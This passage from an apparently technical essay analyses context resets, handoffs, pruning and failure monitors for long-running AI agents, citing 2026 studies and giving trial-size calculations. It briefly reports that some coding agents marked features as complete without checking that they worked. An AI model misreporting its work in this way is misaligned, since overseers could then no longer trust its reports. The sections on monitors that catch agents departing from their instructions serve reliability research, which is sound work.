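| 0.3 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.123 |
| 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| 0.8 | 0.360 | 0.004 | 0.364 |

The total risk is lowest, at about 0.123, when the agent carries over roughly a quarter of its state. This is only 12% less than the risk when it carries over nothing. Carrying over half is slightly worse than carrying over nothing, and carrying over 80% is much worse. A different penalty would change these figures, and the best share to carry over would be higher in a job that depends heavily on earlier discoveries.

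In the model, a handoff keeps the same share of errors as of knowledge. A handoff that kept 80% of the knowledge but only 20% of the errors would have a total risk of 0.064, about half the lowest value in the table. Better selection of what to pass on can therefore reduce the risk much more than finding the best length for an indiscriminate summary.

Choosing what to hand off is difficult because the agent writing the handoff usually treats its own mistakes as correct. It can still label its guesses and keep the evidence next to each conclusion. Tests help because their results don't depend on the agent's assumptions. A feature list is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and ericfode notes that Anthropic's agents often marked features as complete without checking that they worked end to end.

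## Fixed schedules, triggered resets and how to test them

A harness needs a rule for when to reset an agent, as well as for what to put in the handoff. It can reset the agent after a set number of hours or tokens, when the agent completes a subtask, or when something seems to be wrong. Resets at the best fixed interval, derived earlier, depend only on the agent's age, so a run in trouble is reset at the same age as one that is going well.

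### Clocks, tokens and subtasks

A clock is useful against idling because it keeps counting when the agent has stopped working. If an agent answers every request to continue with a full stop, as two of the island agents sometimes did, its context fills very slowly and a token limit might not trigger a reset for days. But a clock counts an hour of waiting for tests the same as an hour of reading files, although reading adds far more to the context.

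A token threshold suits failures that depend on how full the context is. Docker's guide to its agent, *Managing Context & Compaction*, describes a common version in which the agent, by default, compacts its history once estimated use passes 90% of the context window. Developers can change this threshold or switch automatic compaction off.

The 90% rule keeps requests from outgrowing the window, but failures may become more likely well before the window is 90% full. The rule triggers compaction at 180,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window and at 900,000 tokens in a million-token window, so changing models can unintentionally make cycles five times as long. Docker's sample configuration uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic found wrapping up its work too early near the limit, so compacting at 90% may be too late for that model.

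An agent can also restart itself. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes an agent that runs as an ordinary operating-system process and calls the standard Unix operation exec when its context is nearly full. Exec replaces a running program with a new one but keeps its process number, environment variables (short pieces of stored text) and open files. In Quine, the new program is normally a fresh copy of the agent with the same task and an empty context. The old copy can leave notes in the environment variables or in files, and the new one continues reading the input where the old one stopped.

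Ke tried this on eight tasks that involved searching through conversations, such as finding the sixth short essay about distance. The agent restarted itself nine times on a 178,000-token input and about twelve times on a 279,000-token input. One handoff contained little more than the number of essays found so far, the position in the text and part of an essay.

Quine succeeded on all eight searches, while a model given each full conversation at once failed on five. Resets can't explain Quine's advantage on three of those five, because the inputs were 4,000 to 7,000 tokens long and Quine never restarted. Only three searches were long enough to need restarts, and Ke presents them as a demonstration that the method works, not as a measure of performance.

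A token limit can also interrupt an agent at a bad moment. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed a small model through 12 scheduled summaries on competition maths problems. After each summary, the model continued with only the problem and the summary, as it would after a reset. Its answers changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times, so about 40% of these changes were for the worse.

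Li and colleagues then let the model decide when to summarise. At regular checkpoints, the harness prompts it to say whether it has completed a subtask and to quote evidence from its own work. It summarises only if the answer is yes, and not in the middle of a derivation or when it is stuck. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of difficult search questions.

| Model | No summaries | Summary at 30% of the context window | Summary after a completed subtask |
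|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6% | 59.3% | 63.9% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9% | 54.7% | 59.2% |

Letting GLM-4.7-Flash decide when to summarise, without the written criteria, gave a score of 41.0%, about the same as the fixed threshold. The criteria also led the models to summarise earlier, usually well before 30% of the window was full. Li and colleagues did not test a lower fixed threshold on these questions, so some of the gain may come from summarising earlier rather than at better moments.

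The rule against summarising when stuck conflicts with resetting an agent at the first sign of trouble. If a model hasn't identified why it is stuck, it may include the cause in its summary and carry it into the next context.

### Warning signs, missed alarms and false alarms

A reset triggered by signs of trouble prevents failures only if the signs appear mainly in runs that have become riskier, and early enough to act on. Repetition often appears too late. An agent that has run the same useless command five times has already stopped working correctly, so a reset at that point shortens the failure but doesn't prevent it.

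The agent from an earlier example shows how much a good warning can help. It makes its first small error at a rate of 0.1 per hour, and its hazard then rises from 0.01 to 0.20 per hour. Suppose a monitor detects these errors after half an hour on average and triggers a reset that removes them.

| When the harness resets the agent | Chance of surviving 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Never | 14% |
| Every two hours | 54% |
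| On an alarm, if the monitor notices every error | 65% |
| On an alarm, if the monitor misses 30% of errors | 40% |
| Every two hours and on an alarm, if the monitor misses 30% of errors | 63% |

Errors that the monitor misses do a lot of harm because they stay in the context until the agent fails, whereas a scheduled reset removes them within two hours. In this example, the schedule does better than the monitor if the monitor misses more than about 12% of errors. Using both recovers most of the loss.

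Like an unnecessary scheduled reset, a false alarm takes six minutes in these examples and risks a bad handoff. Even a fairly accurate monitor can raise many false alarms. One that checks a healthy agent every ten minutes and is wrong 5% of the time raises 0.3 per hour, three times the agent's error rate. The resets they trigger would take up about 3% of running time. Still, false and correct alarms together would cause about 0.4 resets per hour, fewer than the 0.5 per hour of the two-hour schedule.

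A harness can also respond to an alarm with something milder than a reset. Nanda, Khan and Maddila (2026), in *Wink*, found that coding agents at Meta departed from their instructions, reasoned badly or misused tools in about 30% of runs. Their system monitors agents for such behaviour and adds advice to their context. In a live comparison, it reduced failed tool calls, tokens per session and how often engineers had to step in.

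A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers advice, but advice leaves the old mistakes in the context. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that the comparison ran for 15 days and that a language model judged whether each agent had recovered by looking only at its next 15 steps. An agent could therefore count as recovered and still fail its task or repeat the mistake later.

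### When refreshing helps and when it harms

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how what they call a refresh affects runs that need one and runs that don't. In a refresh, the harness checks the environment again and adds the current observation to the context. This differs from a context reset because the rest of the context stays the same.

One study tested an agent based on Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. A quarter of the way through each task, the researchers either left the agent's latest observation alone or replaced it with an outdated one. They then continued each run twice from the same point, once with a refresh and once without, so any difference in the outcome must come from the refresh.

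Among 106 tasks with outdated observations, the refresh turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. When the observations were correct, it turned two failures into successes and six successes into failures. Neither net effect was statistically distinguishable from zero, but an average alone would not have shown how many individual outcomes changed.

New information explains only part of the benefit. In a separate test, the refresh turned ten failures into successes, and eight of these tasks also succeeded when the harness made a new observation but withheld it from the agent. Interruption alone can evidently change an agent's course, so a fair test of resets needs a control group in which the harness interrupts the agent without clearing the context.

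Xiao and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model to decide when to refresh. It estimates whether the agent has received a faulty observation and how likely the run is to succeed with and without a refresh. They tested it on 75 new tasks, each with correct, slightly outdated, more outdated and missing observations.

Refreshes raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and harming two. The model raised no false alarms in the 75 runs with correct observations, but it refreshed only one of the 75 runs with missing observations. A detector that looked only for faulty observations and intervened about as often raised success by 2.0 points, rescuing six runs and harming none. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance, so it is uncertain whether predicting the benefit of a refresh works better than detecting errors.

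A full reset removes far more than a refresh adds, so these counts can't be used to estimate the effects of resets. But the same method would work for resets if a harness copied a running agent, reset one copy and compared how the two finish.

### Restarting only part of an agent

A microreboot restarts one component of a program and leaves the rest running. It works if the fault lies inside that component and the component keeps its important data somewhere else.

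Subagents make something similar possible for agents. A main agent gives part of the job to another agent, which starts with an empty context and returns only its result. If the subagent gets stuck, the harness can replace it and leave the main agent's context intact. In one of Ke's demonstrations, an agent limited to eight turns had to search 1,000 files. It started ten subagents, some of which started their own, for a total of 36 sessions. Docker's agent lets a user compact one subagent's session without affecting the others.

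Subagents also slow the growth of the main context, because their failed attempts and long tool results never enter it. But the main agent may accept a wrong result from a subagent, and replacing the subagent afterwards doesn't remove that result from the main context. A subagent has only the information in its instructions, which can omit a constraint just as a handoff can.

Trying a partial restart before a full reset saves time on average if the partial restart's duration is less than its chance of working multiplied by the full reset's duration. If restarting a subagent takes one minute and a full reset takes six, trying the subagent restart first saves time when it fixes more than one problem in six.

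### Pruning the context continuously

A harness can also remove old material bit by bit instead of clearing everything at once. Docker offers a simple version in which the agent replaces old tool results with a placeholder once they exceed a token budget.

*Beyond Compaction* describes a more selective method. The agent labels each stretch of work as exploration or action, and names the explorations that each action relied on. When the context exceeds 80,000 tokens, the harness deletes material from the oldest completed actions first, since their results are already in the files. The harness keeps each exploration until every action that relied on it has been removed, and never deletes the user's messages. The deletions follow fixed rules, so they can't introduce false statements as a summary might.

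The developers tested their system with GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. In each of five runs, the agent worked through all of them in a single session and used over 80 million tokens. It solved 68.25% of the tasks on average, compared with 68.40% when every task had its own session.

Starting a new session for every task amounts to a perfect reset, because no task needs anything from the one before. The result suggests that such resets add little if the harness already keeps the context small. It doesn't show that pruning preserves what a long job needs, since the agent could safely forget finished tasks.

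The sample is also too small to rule out a small loss. If all 445 attempts (five runs of 89 tasks) were independent, chance could produce a difference of about six percentage points. An average over the whole session could also hide a modest decline towards the end. On three other sets of tasks, with three runs each, the single session scored between three points lower and three points higher than separate sessions.

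In a smaller trial, the developers gave the agent tasks in real code repositories, with later tasks building on earlier ones. Pruning cost 23% less than compaction. But the agent using pruning got stuck in a loop while setting up an emulator to test changes to the Linux kernel, and needed human help. The harness doesn't delete work in progress, so failed attempts may have stayed in the context and sustained the loop.

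Other pruning methods remove irrelevant lines from tool results, with mixed success. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) reports that its method raised MiMo-V2-Flash's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified by 3.8%. However, *Context Pruning for Coding Agents via Multi-Rubric Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that an earlier version, SWE-Pruner, increased Claude Opus 4.6's token use by 6.6%, probably because it removed code that the agent then had to reread.

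### Trials that varied the interval

In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of reset intervals than any other study described here. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on six sets of tasks, including software repair, web research and customer service. When the context reached a threshold, which ranged from 6,000 to 36,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary and the harness started a new conversation with the original task and that summary. They call this compaction, but it is a context reset as defined here.

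Opus 4.5's success rate ranged from 3.7 percentage points lower to 5.6 points higher than when it kept the full history, and GPT 5.6 Sol's ranged from 3.3 points lower to 4.4 points higher. Each model lost more than two points in at most five of its 22 combinations of threshold and task set.

Belcak and colleagues also tried a reset after every action. Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.0% to 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified and from 47.2% to 51.8% on Terminal-Bench. GPT 5.6 Sol's score fell from 84.4% to 82.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 87.6% to 84.3% on Terminal-Bench, where the drop amounts to three tasks. On tasks like these, a short summary can evidently carry almost everything the agent needs for its next step.

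Many tasks were too short to test the longer intervals. GPT 5.6 Sol's best result on SWE-bench Verified was a gain of 4.4 points with a threshold of 36,000 tokens, but the median task in that condition never used more than 22,000. More than half of the tasks therefore had no reset, and some of the gain may be chance.

The compaction trial by Salle and colleagues used longer tasks, but its thresholds correspond to only 16% to 38% of the context window for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so it couldn't show whether compaction helps these models when their windows are nearly full. For GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, the same thresholds covered 40% to 95%, and performance declined in runs with more than about eight compactions.

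*Beyond Compaction* also varied its token budget. Budgets above 120,000 tokens raised costs without improving accuracy. A budget of about 50,000 cost up to two thirds less than those larger budgets, with no measurable loss of accuracy. However, tasks took up to twice as long because the agent had to explore the same code again.

All three trials measured scores on separate tasks. None measured how often agents failed per hour during jobs lasting several days, which is what the renewal model predicts.

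### A randomised test

A direct test would randomly assign runs to different reset intervals, keeping the model, tools and handoff instructions the same. Each task should run under every interval. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so if one interval got more of the hard tasks, that could hide the interval's effect.

The jobs must last for several cycles, and later work must depend on earlier work. *CTXAgent* (2026) builds test sessions in which the agent needs information from 3 to 90 turns earlier, or up to 200 in the longest session. It rejects sets of independent questions that the agent can answer with a single command, because compaction can't lower the score if the agent never needs anything from its context.

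The operator should define failures in advance and have reviewers inspect every run at the same times, without knowing its reset interval. If the harness detected silent failures only at resets, it would detect them sooner in the group with shorter intervals.

Three outcomes matter in these tests. Failures per hour show whether more frequent resets lower the hazard. Lost work is the time spent on results that someone had to discard or redo. Completed output per hour also reflects the time agents spend on handoffs and on relearning what they knew before a reset, so a group could have fewer failures and still finish less.

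Two more groups of agents would help explain the result. One would never reset. The other would write a handoff on schedule but keep its context, which would separate the effect of clearing the context from the effect of pausing to take notes.

Copying runs partway through would take less compute than running every job from the start. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) similarly takes successful runs, compacts their contexts partway and checks whether the agent can still finish. Since these runs had already succeeded, the method can show whether compaction harms a run, but not whether it rescues one that would have failed. A test of resets would also have to include runs that later failed.

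The size of the trial depends mainly on the number of failures. If both groups run for the same total time, and R is the ratio of their failure rates, the number needed is approximately

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln R)².

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5% if the intervals make no difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size. Dividing the number of failures by the average failure rate gives the total running time. The table uses the failure rates of the illustrative agent.

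| Intervals compared | Failure rates per hour | Failures needed | Agent-hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour and 4 hours | 0.01 and 0.04 | 17 | 680 |
| 2 hours and 4 hours | 0.02 and 0.04 | 66 | 2,200 |
| 2 hours and 3 hours | 0.02 and 0.03 | 191 | 7,600 |
| 2 hours and 2.5 hours | 0.02 and 0.025 | 631 | 28,000 |

To detect a doubling from 0.02 to 0.04 failures per hour, each group would need to run for 1,100 hours, producing about 22 failures in one and 44 in the other. Fifty agents working in parallel could do this in two days. The formula assumes that failures are independent, so ten failures caused by one incorrect note in a single run should not count as ten. Counting only the first failure in each run avoids this problem, but it misses later failures caused by errors that build up over many cycles.

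Comparing very different intervals first makes sense because telling them apart takes far fewer observed failures, and small differences may not matter much. For the illustrative agent, resetting every four hours instead of every two doubles the failure rate but lowers uptime by only about one percentage point. The larger trials needed to compare similar intervals are worth running mainly when a single failure would ruin the job.

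The result applies only to the model and harness in the trial. Anthropic no longer needed resets with its next model, and frequent compaction hurt only one of the two GPT models that Salle and colleagues tested. A new model can change how quickly errors accumulate, how well the agent writes handoffs and how much a full context degrades its performance, and the best reset interval depends on all three.

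More reliable models also take longer to test. If the failure rates fell to 0.002 and 0.004 per hour, detecting the same doubling would take 22,000 agent-hours. An operator could permanently assign a small, random share of ordinary jobs to shorter and longer reset intervals, and begin a new count whenever the model changes, instead of starting a new trial for every release. Meta's comparison of agents with and without Wink shows that a company can run such experiments on live work.
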